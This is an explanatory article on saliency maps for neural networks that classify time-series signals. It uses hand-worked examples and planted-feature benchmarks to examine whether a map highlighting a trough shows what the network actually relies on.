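# When a saliency map highlights the trough of a signal: does it show the feature the network uses?

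## Signals, classifiers, saliency maps and faithfulness

A saliency map gives each of a neural network's input values a score meant to show how much that value mattered to the network's output. Researchers often draw these maps for networks that classify signals. A signal is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as a heart recording, a weather record or the brightness of a star. Classes of signals often differ in a small local shape, and one of the simplest is a trough, or dip.

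Suppose someone trains a network to classify signals in which a trough distinguishes two classes, and a saliency map of the trained network has its highest scores at the trough. Does this show that the network uses the trough to tell the classes apart?

### A signal with a trough, and a network to classify it

A simple example is a signal of 100 time steps that stays near zero with some noise, except that in class B, but not class A, the values drop to about −3 for ten steps and then return. The lowest part of this trough is its bottom, the steep sides are its flanks, and the level parts on either side are its shoulders. The trough is a discriminative feature, a property of the input that differs between the classes and so can be used to tell them apart.

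One-dimensional convolutional networks are commonly used to classify such data. *Time Series Classification from Scratch with Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Yan and Oates, 2016) describes a simple one. Its first layer applies filters, which are short rows of weights that slide along the signal. At each position, the network multiplies a filter's weights by the signal values beneath them and adds the products, so the result is large where the signal resembles the filter. A filter with negative weights in the middle and positive weights at both ends responds to dips. The network then sets negative results to zero, a step called ReLU, and passes the output to another layer of filters. It has three such layers, with filters 8, 5 and 3 steps wide, so each result in the last layer depends on 14 consecutive time steps of the signal (8 + 4 + 2).

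The activation Aₖ(t) is the output of filter k in the last layer at time t. The network averages each filter's activations over the whole signal (global average pooling), then computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of these averages. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The training labels give only the class of each signal, not the location of the trough.

### How the main methods score a time step

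Shickel and Rashidi (2020) note in *Sequential Interpretability*, their review of methods for ordered data, that most saliency methods began with images. For signals, time steps take the place of pixels. Below, x is the signal, xᵢ is its value at step i, and S(x) is the network's output for the class in question. S is the raw class score in some papers and the probability in others.

The gradient map goes back to Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They start from a linear classifier, where the size of each weight shows how much the corresponding input counts. A deep network is not linear, but in the close neighbourhood of one particular input a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives:

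aᵢ = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

A high score means that a small change at step i would move the output a lot. Because the score is an absolute value, it doesn't show whether the output would rise or fall.

Multiplying the derivative by the value itself gives gradient × input:

aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes gradient × input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. A step whose value is already zero therefore gets a score of zero, however sensitive the network is to it.

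Both scores can be zero even when the input matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Something similar can happen when a trough is so deep that the network's output has levelled off.

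Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a reference input x′, a "neutral" signal that stands for the absence of whatever mattered, to the actual signal:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + u(x − x′))/∂xᵢ du

In the one-variable case, with a reference of 0, the formula gives x a score of 1, which is the whole change in output. In general, the scores add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice they replace the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points. They advise choosing a reference that carries no signal of its own and gives a network output near zero, such as a black image for an object recogniser. For signals, people often use a line of zeros. In the example above, that is a flat signal without a trough, which seems reasonably neutral. A line of zeros is much less obviously neutral for signals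 that rest at some other level.

Occlusion needs no derivatives. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a picture and recorded the classifier's output at each position, because they wanted to know whether the network located the object or merely used its surroundings. For a signal:

aᵢ = S(x) − S(x with a window around step i overwritten)

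Whoever computes the map has to choose the width of the window and the values to write into it.

The class activation map makes use of the architecture. If global average pooling comes directly before the output layer, the class score is a weighted sum of averaged activations, and one can undo the averaging and see what each moment contributed. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced it for images, and Wang and colleagues wrote it for time, with wₖ the weight that connects filter k to the class:

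M(t) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(t)

These values sum exactly to the class score, apart from a constant factor and any bias term. This breakdown is exact only at the last layer, because each activation in the network above combines 14 time steps and the formula doesn't specify how much each step contributes.

Grad-CAM extends the idea to convolutional networks without that particular ending. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replace the output weights with averaged gradients and keep only the positive part, where T is the number of time steps in the last layer:

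αₖ = (1/T) Σₜ ∂S/∂Aₖ(t)

L(t) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(t))

In Wang and colleagues' network, αₖ equals wₖ up to a constant factor, so Grad-CAM gives the class activation map with its negative values set to zero. When the last layer is shorter than the signal, the user stretches the map to the signal's length. *Saliency Map-Guided Knowledge Discovery for Subclass Identification with LLM-Based Symbolic Approximations* (2025) uses Grad-CAM on time series in this way, with one score between 0 and 1 for each time step.

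These formulas measure different things, so two maps of the same network can disagree even when both are computed correctly. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to the input, and occlusion measures the effect of a large one. Integrated gradients measures the effect of moving from a chosen reference to the input, and the two activation maps show a share of the last layer's activations.

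### Informative, relied upon, plausible

When a saliency map highlights a trough, people tend to merge three questions. The first is whether the trough differs between the classes, which anyone can check without a network by comparing the two sets of signals. The second is whether the network relies on the trough, that is, whether its output depends on the trough in the way that separates the classes. The third is the map's plausibility, or whether it looks right to a person who knows about the trough.

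A saliency map can highlight the trough even when the classifier does not detect troughs. In this example, the noise in the signals above has a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier only averages all 100 values and calls the signal class B if the average is below −0.15. Ten steps at −3 lower the average by 0.3, while noise moves it by only about 0.1, so the classifier is right about 93 per cent of the time. If an entire class B signal is raised by 0.3, the shape of the trough stays the same, but the classifier will usually get it wrong. Yet if S is the negative of the average, gradient × input gives each step the score −xᵢ/100, which is about 0.03 inside the trough and around zero elsewhere, so the map highlights the trough just as a person would hope.

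The phrase "uses the trough" is ambiguous. The averager does depend on the values in the trough, since they lower the average, but a network can depend on the values at those time steps without depending on the shape they form. Saliency maps assign scores to time steps, so even a perfect map would be more direct evidence of dependence on the values than on the shape.

Wang and colleagues' architecture can implement the averager. One filter passes on the positive values, another passes on the negative ones, and the pooling layer does the averaging. Training may not produce an averager, though, because a dip detector does better on these signals.

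A network can also rely on part of a signal that, by itself, carries no information about the class. Suppose each recording is shifted up or down as a whole by a random amount unrelated to its class. The network can estimate this shift from a flat stretch far from the trough and subtract it to measure the trough's depth more accurately. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) studies such inputs, called suppressors, which are statistically independent of the class but improve the prediction when combined with other inputs. A saliency map that highlighted the flat stretch would correctly show a feature the network uses, even though it would look like a mistake.

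### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is the agreement between a saliency map and what the network actually relies on. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to humans. They wrote about language models, but the distinction applies directly to saliency maps. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. A reader who finds a highlighted trough convincing has therefore judged only the map's plausibility.

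Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat-map as a testable claim that some parts of the input matter more to the decision than others. They point out that defenders of this claim usually also assume that the parts contribute independently of one another. Troughs fit that assumption poorly because a trough's depth is the difference between its bottom and its shoulders. The contribution of either depends on the other, so any division of credit between them is partly a convention. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's broader advice to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since every explanation simplifies and will fail somewhere.

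The degree of faithfulness is hard to measure. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that a model's decision process is not directly observable, so researchers rely on proxies with different assumptions. Two common proxies are comprehensiveness, which measures how much the output falls when the inputs that the map ranks highest are removed, and sufficiency, which measures how well the output is preserved when only those inputs remain. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), different measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite order.

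Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank two saliency maps of the same trough in opposite orders, so neither map is simply the faithful one. Suppose a network recognises the trough whenever at least one complete flank is present. One map marks the whole left flank, and another marks half of each flank. Removing what the first map marks leaves the right flank intact, so the output holds and the map does badly on comprehensiveness. Keeping only the left flank also preserves the output, so the map does well on sufficiency. The second map has the opposite results, because removing the marked halves breaks both flanks, and keeping only those halves leaves neither flank complete.

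### Why researchers plant features

With real signals, it is rarely clear which feature a network uses. In presenting *xaitimesynth*, a software package for testing saliency methods on signals, Baer (2026) notes that real datasets seldom record which time points drive a prediction. *ShapeX* (2025) has the same problem, because most datasets in the public time-series archive it uses lack such labels. A cardiologist could mark the part of a heart trace that matters to cardiologists, but a network trained on the same traces may have learned to use something else.

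A surprising saliency map can have several causes. If the map of a heart trace doesn't highlight the dip that an expert would point to, the method may be poor, or it may be correctly showing that the network doesn't use the dip. Altering the signal to find out can make the cause harder to identify, because the altered signal may resemble nothing in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues report that every empirical evaluation they could think of failed to tell these causes apart, so they turned to axioms instead.

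Researchers can remove part of the uncertainty by planting the feature themselves. They generate the signals, add a trough to one class at a known place, and record that place in a ground-truth mask, against which they score the saliency map. According to a catalogue of evaluation methods from DFKI, the German research centre for artificial intelligence, comparing a map with human annotations tests its plausibility. Comparing it with a ground truth that is uniquely defined by how the data were generated can test its faithfulness, which the catalogue calls fidelity.

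That second comparison assumes that an accurate network must be using the intended feature, as DFKI's catalogue states openly. Baer is more cautious: if only the planted feature distinguishes the classes, an accurate network probably relies on it, unless the generation process left some accidental difference that serves as a shortcut. The averager shows that even this inference can fail, since its signals contain only a trough and noise, with no accidental difference. High enough accuracy would rule out the averager, which cannot exceed about 93 per cent, but that argument required some knowledge of the signals and of one specific alternative to the trough. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and warn against judging faithfulness by any human-provided answer key, because such keys record what the model should do. Their warning also covers a ground-truth mask, which is a very good answer key but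 still records where the experimenter put the trough.

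## How each saliency method comes to highlight a trough

The averager depended on the values in the trough but did not respond to their shape. A trough can also be identical in both classes, so no network could use it to tell them apart. Several saliency methods still highlight such a trough, and an example with five time steps is small enough to check by hand.

### A trough that both classes share

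Take one signal from each class:

A = (0, −1, −4, −1, 0.5)

B = (0, −1, −4, −1, −0.5)

Steps 2 to 4 form the trough, with its bottom at step 3. Only the last value differs. The network adds up the values and then adds 6, and a positive output means class A:

S(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 6

The output is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, so the network classifies both correctly. The whole difference between the two outputs comes from the last value.

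Every derivative of S is 1, so the gradient map is flat. The map is accurate, since raising any of the five values by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1, but it highlights none of them.

With gradient × input, the scores for A are therefore the signal itself, (0, −1, −4, −1, 0.5). Their absolute values add up to 6.5. The bottom of the trough gets 4 of this, or about 62 per cent, and the last value gets 0.5, or about 8 per cent. The whole trough, including its flanks, gets 92 per cent.

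Integrated gradients from a reference input of zeros give the same scores, because the gradient is 1 all along the path. Occlusion that replaces one step at a time with zero does too, changing the output by 4 at the bottom of the trough and by 0.5 at the last value. For a network that only adds up its inputs, all three methods are the same calculation, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

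The signs of the scores are of limited help. In signal A the trough's scores are negative, so it pushes the output towards class B. Plots often hide this because people commonly keep only the absolute values, as Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) note in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*. Even with the signs, a map of signal B that explains the score for class B (which is −S) gives the bottom of the trough +4, which looks like strong evidence for B. But the trough pushes just as hard towards B in signal A, where the constant 6 and the last value outweigh it.

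Overwriting the bottom of the trough with zero raises both outputs by 4. Signal B goes from −0.5 to 3.5, so the network now classifies it as A, while signal A goes from 0.5 to 4.5 and is still classified as A. The output therefore depends on the trough, but the trough doesn't distinguish the two signals. Their outputs still differ by 1 after it is removed, whereas overwriting the last value makes the signals identical. Someone who removed the trough only from B would see the classification flip and probably conclude, wrongly, that the trough is what distinguishes B from A.

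The activation maps are no more reliable. If Wang and colleagues' architecture implements this network in the same way as the averager, the class activation map of A is again the signal itself. Grad-CAM discards the negative part, so for signal A it highlights only the last value. That is correct, but only because the deciding value happens to be the only one above zero. For signal B and class B, Grad-CAM gives (0, 1, 4, 1, 0.5), with 62 per cent of the total at the bottom of the trough.

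### The choice of reference input

The bottom of the trough scores highly because it lies far from zero. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) points out that gradient × input implicitly uses an all-zero reference input. Shrikumar and colleagues had already used an explicit reference in their 2016 paper introducing DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. *TIMING* (2025), which adapts integrated gradients to time series, shows that integrated gradients with a zero reference also multiplies each value by its average gradient along the path. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, warns that a zero reference conflates being important to the model with being different from zero.

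In the example, the scores from zero add up to −5.5, which is the output for A (0.5) minus the output for a line of zeros (6). They therefore explain why the output is 0.5 instead of the 6 that a flat signal would give. The trough is a good answer to that question, but what separates A from B is a different question. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) says that an explicit reference has the advantage of making the question visible, but concedes that choosing one is not trivial.

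The table gives the integrated gradients of signal A for five references. The network is the same throughout.

| Reference input | Output there | Scores for signal A |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 6 | (0, −1, −4, −1, 0.5) |
| A flat line at −1.2 | 0 | (1.2, 0.2, −2.8, 0.2, 1.7) |
| The nearest signal with output 0 | 0 | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) |
| The midpoint of A and B | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0.5) |
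| Signal B | −0.5 | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) |

Sundararajan and colleagues' advice to pick a reference with an output near zero rules out the line of zeros here, but not the flat line at −1.2, which also contains no pattern. The average of all ten values in the two signals is −1.2, so this line is equivalent to a zero reference after subtracting the mean of the data, as Wang and colleagues do before training. With this reference, the bottom of the trough still gets the largest score, 46 per cent of the total, against 28 per cent for the last value.

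Morasso and colleagues argue that a neutral reference must lie on the decision boundary, where the network favours neither class. They also observe that a reference far from the data gives very similar maps for both classes. That happens here with a reference of zero, where the maps of A and B differ only in the sign of their smallest non-zero score. But the three middle rows of the table all lie on the boundary and give three quite different maps, so this condition alone is not enough to choose a reference. Their procedure has a second step that selects one boundary point for each input.

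The midpoint of the two classes works as a reference because it contains the same trough as the signal, so the differences there are zero and the last value gets all the attribution. A reference from the other class has the same effect. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) uses patches from tumour-free microscope slides of tissue as the reference for slides with a tumour, and reports clearer maps. With signals, it helps if the troughs line up. If the trough falls early in one recording and late in the other, the two don't cancel, and the map highlights both places.

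However, a value equal to the reference gets a score of zero whatever the network does with it. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a blood sugar level of zero, which would be fatal. With a zero reference, integrated gradients would assign it no importance. Suppose a network uses the last value only when the signal contains a trough. The midpoint map would again give all the importance to the last value, so readers could not tell from it that the trough has to be there.

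A zero reference has another problem when every training signal contains a trough. The path from a flat line then begins with signals unlike any in the training data. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes, the training data don't constrain the gradients there, yet those gradients go into the scores. This is harmless for the adding network because its gradient is the same everywhere, but a trained network's gradient may vary.

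Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, showed that some saliency maps change even when the network's predictions stay the same. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then subtracted 1 from every pixel and made a second network with first-layer biases adjusted to compensate. The two networks had the same weights, gradients and predictions, and both were 98.3 per cent accurate. Their gradient maps were also the same, but their maps from gradient × input and from integrated gradients with a reference of zero differed. Integrated gradients gave matching maps when the reference was the darkest pixel value, which shifts with the data. But when they added a chequered pattern to the inputs instead of a constant, and again adjusted the network to compensate, the pattern appeared in the maps from both references.

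### A network that does measure the trough

For comparison, let the two classes be a deep trough, (0, −1, −4, −1, 0), and a shallow one, (0, −1, −2, −1, 0), and let the network measure how far the bottom lies below the shoulders:

S(x) = (x₁ + x₅)/2 − x₃ − 3

The output is 1 for the deep trough and −1 for the shallow one. The trough separates the classes, and the network relies on its depth. Gradient × input gives the deep signal the scores (0, 0, 4, 0, 0). The highest score is at step 3, which is also where the adding network's score was largest in absolute value. The position of the largest score is therefore not enough to tell whether a network relies on the trough or merely adds it in.

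Other maps do distinguish this pair. The gradient was flat before, but its size is now 1 at the bottom, 0.5 at each shoulder and zero on the flanks. Integrated gradients, with the midpoint of the classes as the baseline, now assign all the attribution to the bottom.

Gradient × input gives the shoulders no score only because they lie at zero, even though the network measures depth against them. If the whole recording sits 5 higher, the deep signal becomes (5, 4, 1, 4, 5). Its depth and the network's output are unchanged, and this time no bias needs adjusting. But gradient × input now gives (2.5, 0, −1, 0, 2.5), with 83 per cent of the total magnitude on the shoulders and 17 per cent at the bottom, so the map's peak moves from the trough to the shoulders.

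### Deep troughs that get no score

A network can also depend on the trough and on nothing else and still produce a map without a trough in it. Here is the earlier one-variable example turned upside down:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 + x₃)

The output is 0 when there is no dip at step 3. It rises to 1 as x₃ falls to −1, then saturates, staying at 1 for any deeper trough. At x₃ = −4 the derivative is zero, so the gradient map is zero everywhere, and so is gradient × input, as *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) points out for the original version. A faint dip to −0.5 would get a score, but the deep trough gets none.

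Integrated gradients and occlusion, both with a reference of zero, correctly give step 3 a score of 1. But the midpoint reference, which worked well before, now fails. If the other class has x₃ = 0, the midpoint is −2, where the output is already 1, so the trough gets a score of 0. Comparing the outputs for the reference and the signal would reveal the problem, because they are equal, leaving no difference to explain.

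In the 2016 paper that introduced DeepLIFT, Shrikumar and colleagues already observed that a ReLU unit with an output of zero has a gradient of zero, although its inactivity can carry information. They tested this on 200-letter DNA sequences with planted patterns. The positive class contained two patterns, GATA and CAGATG, and the negative class contained only one of them. In the sequence they plotted, DeepLIFT found both patterns and gradient × input missed GATA. This single example was chosen to present a new method, so it shows that the failure can occur but not how often.

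Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, measured how widespread saturation is in a 22-layer network trained to recognise objects in photographs. They took thirty random images, scaled each from black to full brightness, and tracked the output for the predicted class. The output levelled off for all thirty, and for most of them at about a fifth of full brightness. The raw class scores levelled off too, so the softmax function is not the only cause.

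One of their photographs shows this effect on a map. The network recognised a reflex camera with a probability of 0.994, but most of the pixels with large gradients lay beside or above the camera. Blacking out those regions raised the probability to 0.997, so the network didn't need them. They hypothesise that the gradients of important features saturate only after the network has learned the features well, when the input lies far from the decision boundary. If that also holds for signals, the gradient map would be least reliable when a well-trained trough detector is given a typical trough. This evidence comes from one large image network, though, and a small network for signals might saturate less.

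Occlusion has a similar weakness. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a network whose output levels off once the sum of two inputs exceeds 1. The equivalent for a trough with a two-step bottom is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 + x₃ + x₄), where x₃ and x₄ are both −1. Replacing either value with zero leaves the output at 1, so a window one step wide gives both steps a score of zero. Replacing both lowers the output to 0. Real troughs usually span many steps, and any window narrower than the trough can have the same problem.

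They also show that the opposite error occurs just beyond a threshold. For example, ReLU(−x₃ − 3) responds only to troughs deeper than 3. At a depth of 2.99, gradient × input is zero. At 3.01, it jumps to 3.01, although the output has risen by only 0.01. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero give 0.01.

### Flanks and bottom

Many filters respond to differences between neighbouring values and not to low values as such. Suppose that the trough has a flat bottom,

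(0, 0, −4, −4, −4, 0, 0)

and that the network adds up the sizes of all the changes from one step to the next, counting only the part of each change above 1 so that slight noise has no effect. It finds two changes of 4, one on each flank, and the output is 3 + 3 = 6.

The gradient has size 1 at steps 2, 3, 5 and 6, which lie on either side of the two drops. It is zero at step 4, in the middle of the bottom, because moving that value slightly creates no change larger than 1. The map therefore highlights the flanks of the trough but not its centre.

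Occlusion with zero, one step at a time, gives nearly the reverse. Overwriting step 4 splits the trough into two narrow ones with four flanks in total, and the output rises from 6 to 12. Overwriting step 3 or step 5 only narrows the trough, and the output stays at 6. The occlusion map therefore has a score of −6 in the middle of the bottom and zero everywhere else. This network responds only to slopes, and the −6 comes from the edges created by overwriting step 4. A window three steps wide, placed over the whole bottom, removes both flanks and gives a score of 6.

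A real map with this kind of outline comes from a network trained to grade diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Sundararajan and colleagues found that integrated gradients were positive around the edges of the lesions and negative inside them, and they took this to indicate that the network focuses on the boundary. That may well be right, but bright edges don't require a network that detects edges. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* cautions that a blurred copy of the input, used as the reference, favours the parts that change quickly. For the seven-value trough, with a three-step moving average as the reference, the plain adding network gets the scores

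(0, 1.3, −1.3, 0, −1.3, 1.3, 0)

and these lie on the flanks too, though it treats every time step alike. Blurring can't explain the retina map, which used a black reference. However, Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026), in *Time series saliency maps*, cite a 2018 analysis by Adebayo and colleagues in which integrated gradients of a minimal convolutional network turned into an edge detector.

The two flanks may also get unequal credit. A network that requires both a fall and a rise might output the smaller of the two. Sundararajan and colleagues work out the case min(x₁, x₂) with values of 1 and 3 and a reference of zero. Integrated gradients assign all the credit to the smaller input, whereas the Shapley value, which averages over all orders of switching the inputs on, assigns half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. If one flank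 of a trough were slightly smaller than the other, integrated gradients would highlight only the smaller flank, and a reader might think that the network ignores the other.

Slope is also a relation between several time steps, so a map with one score per step cannot show it. Kechris and colleagues built a classifier by hand, with one filter that passes slow waves (around 1 Hz) and another that passes fast waves (around 4 Hz). Integrated gradients over time highlighted moments at regular intervals along the wave, which made it hard to guess what the network does. When they computed the scores over frequencies instead, the map showed only the 1 Hz component for the slow class and only the 4 Hz component for the fast one, matching how they had built the network.

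### Blur and shift in activation maps

Each value of the class activation map in Wang and colleagues' network depends on 14 steps of the signal, so a trough ten steps wide can raise the map across as many as 23 steps (10 + 14 − 1). The raised region may be narrower, because the trained filters may give little weight to the outer steps.

The highlight can also shift away from the feature that triggered it. If the software pads the signal so that its length stays the same in every layer, the map value at time t depends on roughly steps t − 6 to t + 7. Suppose the trough occupies steps 41 to 50 and the last-layer filter responds to a fall about five steps before t. The map then peaks near step 46, in the middle of the trough, even though the filter responded to the fall on the left side. A slope detector can therefore produce a map that seems to come from a detector of low values.

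Pooling between the layers makes the saliency map coarser. Wang and colleagues' network has no pooling before the final average, but a network that halves the length of the signal three times reduces 100 steps to 12 values. When the map is stretched back to full length, each value covers about eight steps, which is most of a ten-step trough. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each window, also discards that value's position within the window.

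Wang and colleagues applied their map to CBF, a standard set of artificial signals with three shapes. For one class, the map highlighted the region of a sharp drop, and they concluded that this region mostly determines the class. The drop itself may matter, but because the stretches are 14 steps long, the highlight could equally come from the level just before or just after it.

Grad-CAM has the same blur, and *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) notes that it can also suffer from saturation. In networks with further layers after the convolutions, the output can level off, and the gradients that weight the filters then shrink to zero. Wang and colleagues' network avoids this problem if S is the raw class score, because only a weighted sum follows the pooling.

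| Method | What draws its score to a trough | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The output changes steeply with the values there | A trough so deep that the output has levelled off |
| Gradient × input | The values lie far from zero and the gradient is not zero | A saturated trough; shoulders that lie at zero; a small value that decides the class |
| Integrated gradients | The values differ from the reference, and the output changes along the path | Anything equal to the reference; the larger of two flanks when the network uses the smaller |
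| Occlusion | Overwriting removes the trough or creates new edges in it | A trough wider than the window, when part of it is enough for the network |
| Class activation map | Filters that count towards the class respond somewhere near the trough | Which of the nearby steps caused the response |
| Grad-CAM | The same, with only the positive part kept | Evidence against the class; features whose effect has saturated in later layers |

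## Planting a feature in a signal and scoring maps against it

Unlike the networks in the last examples, trained networks are too large to check by hand, so researchers test saliency methods on them by planting features in the signals.

### Building the signals

Each signal is the sum of a background n and a feature f:

x = n + f

The background might be noise, a slow trend or a regular wave. The feature is zero except inside a short window. For the trough in the 100-step signals above, f is about −3 on ten consecutive steps and 0 on the other 90. The program that generates a signal also chooses the window, so it can record the ground-truth mask.

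For years, researchers wrote their own code to do this in each study. In March 2026, Baer released *xaitimesynth*, a Python package that combines the steps. A trough is one of its built-in features, and users can combine it with backgrounds such as Gaussian noise, random walks and seasonal waves. They can save the dataset's definition in a short text file so that others can rebuild it. The package scores saliency maps against the stored masks, but users need other software to compute the maps.

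In Baer's example, both classes have background noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a feature with an amplitude of 3 that fills 30 of the 100 steps. The feature is a smooth bump in one class and a burst of waves in the other. Giving each class its own feature is useful because a class with only noise would have a mask of all zeros, and there would be nothing to score its maps against.

The window's position is random. If class B always had its trough at steps 41 to 50 and class A always had a peak at steps 71 to 80, the network could classify signals by where the signal departs from zero, whatever the shape. A map that is always high around step 45 would also match every class B mask, even if it had nothing to do with the signal or the network. With a random position, the same map does little better than chance.

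People often rescale each signal to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before training. If class A is pure noise and class B has the ten-step trough, this changes the background of class B, because the trough lowers the signal's mean and raises its standard deviation. The noise around the trough ends up with a mean of about 0.22 and a standard deviation of about 0.74, compared with 0 and 1 in class A. A network could then classify most signals without using the trough. Rescaling every signal by the same two constants avoids this.

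The last step is to check that the network classifies new signals well, since a map of a network that has learned nothing can't be expected to highlight the feature. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) reports results only for networks that are more than 95 per cent accurate, a threshold that would exclude the averager.

### Precision, recall and chance

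To compare a map with the zeros and ones of a mask, Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues (2026), in *CoLaX*, scale the map to run from 0 to 1, choose a threshold τ, and mark every step that scores at least τ. Two fractions then describe the match:

precision(τ) = marked steps inside the mask / all marked steps

recall(τ) = marked steps inside the mask / all steps in the mask

Precision falls when the map highlights steps outside the trough, and recall falls when it misses part of the trough. A threshold of zero marks every step, so if the trough fills 10 of 100 steps, recall is 1 and precision is 0.10.

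Because no single threshold is obviously right, the usual summary is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies (AUC-PR or AUPRC). It depends only on how the map ranks the steps, so doubling or squaring positive scores leaves it unchanged.

A random ranking has a precision of about 0.10 at every level of recall, since one step in ten belongs to the trough. Its AUC-PR is therefore about 0.10, and a raw score means little until one knows this chance level. Baer's package can correct for it. A simple correction rescales the score so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect ranking stays at 1:

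corrected = (raw − chance) / (1 − chance)

A raw score of 0.55 then becomes (0.55 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 0.5. A map whose top 20 steps alternate between trough and background has a similar raw score, between 0.50 and 0.61 depending on which comes first. If the feature filled 30 steps, as in Baer's example, the same raw 0.55 would rescale to 0.36.

The figure of 0.10 holds for long signals or many signals pooled together. In a single signal of 100 steps, a random ranking averages about 0.14 with the common step-by-step calculation, because a lucky hit early in the ranking raises precision a lot. A corrected score of 0.04 on one short signal is not evidence that the map found the planted feature.

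AUC-ROC is another measure of the ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen trough step scores higher than a randomly chosen step elsewhere, so chance is 0.5 for a trough of any width. When the trough is short, AUC-ROC can be high even if the highest scores fall outside it. Suppose a map puts its ten highest scores on the ten steps just before the trough and its next ten on the trough itself. Its AUC-ROC is 0.89, because the trough outranks the other 80 steps, but its AUC-PR is only 0.33.

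Many papers also report AUP and AUR, the areas under precision and recall as the threshold runs from 0 to 1. Unlike AUC-PR, they depend on the size of the scores as well as their order. If one step at the bottom of the trough scores 1, the other nine trough steps score 0.1 and everything else scores 0, the ranking is perfect, and AUC-PR and AUP are both 1. But AUR is only 0.19, because any threshold above 0.1 marks only one of the ten trough steps. A map can therefore have a low AUR because its peak is sharp, even when it highlights the right steps.

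### Mass and rank

Relevance mass accuracy measures what share of the total score lies inside the mask. With absolute values, it is

Σ |aᵢ| over the mask / Σ |aᵢ| over the whole signal

The shared trough's 92 per cent in the five-step example was a score of this kind. If the mask covers the last value instead, the only one that differs between the two signals, the same map scores 0.08.

Relevance rank accuracy is the fraction of the k highest-scoring steps that lie inside the mask, where k is the number of steps in the mask. For a ten-step trough, k is ten. The pointing game, also in Baer's package, tests only whether the single highest-scoring step lies inside the mask.

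The same map can score well on some of these measures and poorly on another. The averager's gradient × input map is the signal turned upside down and divided by 100. Over many class B signals, its AUC-PR is about 0.9 and its rank accuracy about 0.8, but its mass accuracy is only about 0.3. Noise gives each of the 90 background steps a small score, and together these add up to more than the ten large scores in the trough. A reader who saw only the AUC-PR would probably mistake the averager for a trough detector.

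### How wide to draw the mask

All these scores also depend on where the mask ends. Suppose the ten-step trough has a four-step bottom and a three-step flank on each side, with a five-step shoulder beyond each flank. The mask could cover the bottom only, the whole trough, or the trough with its shoulders. The table gives the corrected AUC-PR of three simple maps under each mask. Each map is zero outside the parts it highlights, and the third gives the bottom higher scores than the shoulders.

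| The map highlights | Mask on the bottom (4 steps) | Mask on the whole trough (10 steps) | Mask on trough and shoulders (20 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bottom | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| The flanks | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| The bottom and the shoulders | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The map of the flanks is worthless under the narrowest mask but scores highest of the three under the middle one. Under the widest mask, the map of the bottom and shoulders scores clearly highest. Yet each map could accurately show what some network uses. The map of the bottom alone would fit a network that responds to low values, the map of the flanks would fit one that responds to slopes, and the map of the bottom and shoulders would fit one that measures the trough's depth against its surroundings.

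The additive construction suggests the middle column, because f is nonzero in those ten steps. But a network that measures depth also depends on the shoulders, where nothing was planted, so a map that correctly highlights them scores lower. The experimenter therefore needs some idea of how the network reads the trough before choosing the mask, and the saliency map was supposed to provide that information.

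Blur adds to the problem. In the network of Wang and colleagues, a ten-step trough can raise the class activation map over as many as 23 steps. If the map is level across those 23 steps and zero elsewhere, its precision against a ten-step mask can't exceed 10/23, and its corrected AUC-PR is 0.37. A mask covering all 23 steps would give it a perfect score. Relevance mass accuracy never falls as the mask widens, because a wider mask includes at least as much of the map. Scores from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless their masks follow the same rule. It seems sensible to choose the mask width before looking at any maps, or to report scores for several widths.

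### The right time step and the wrong channel

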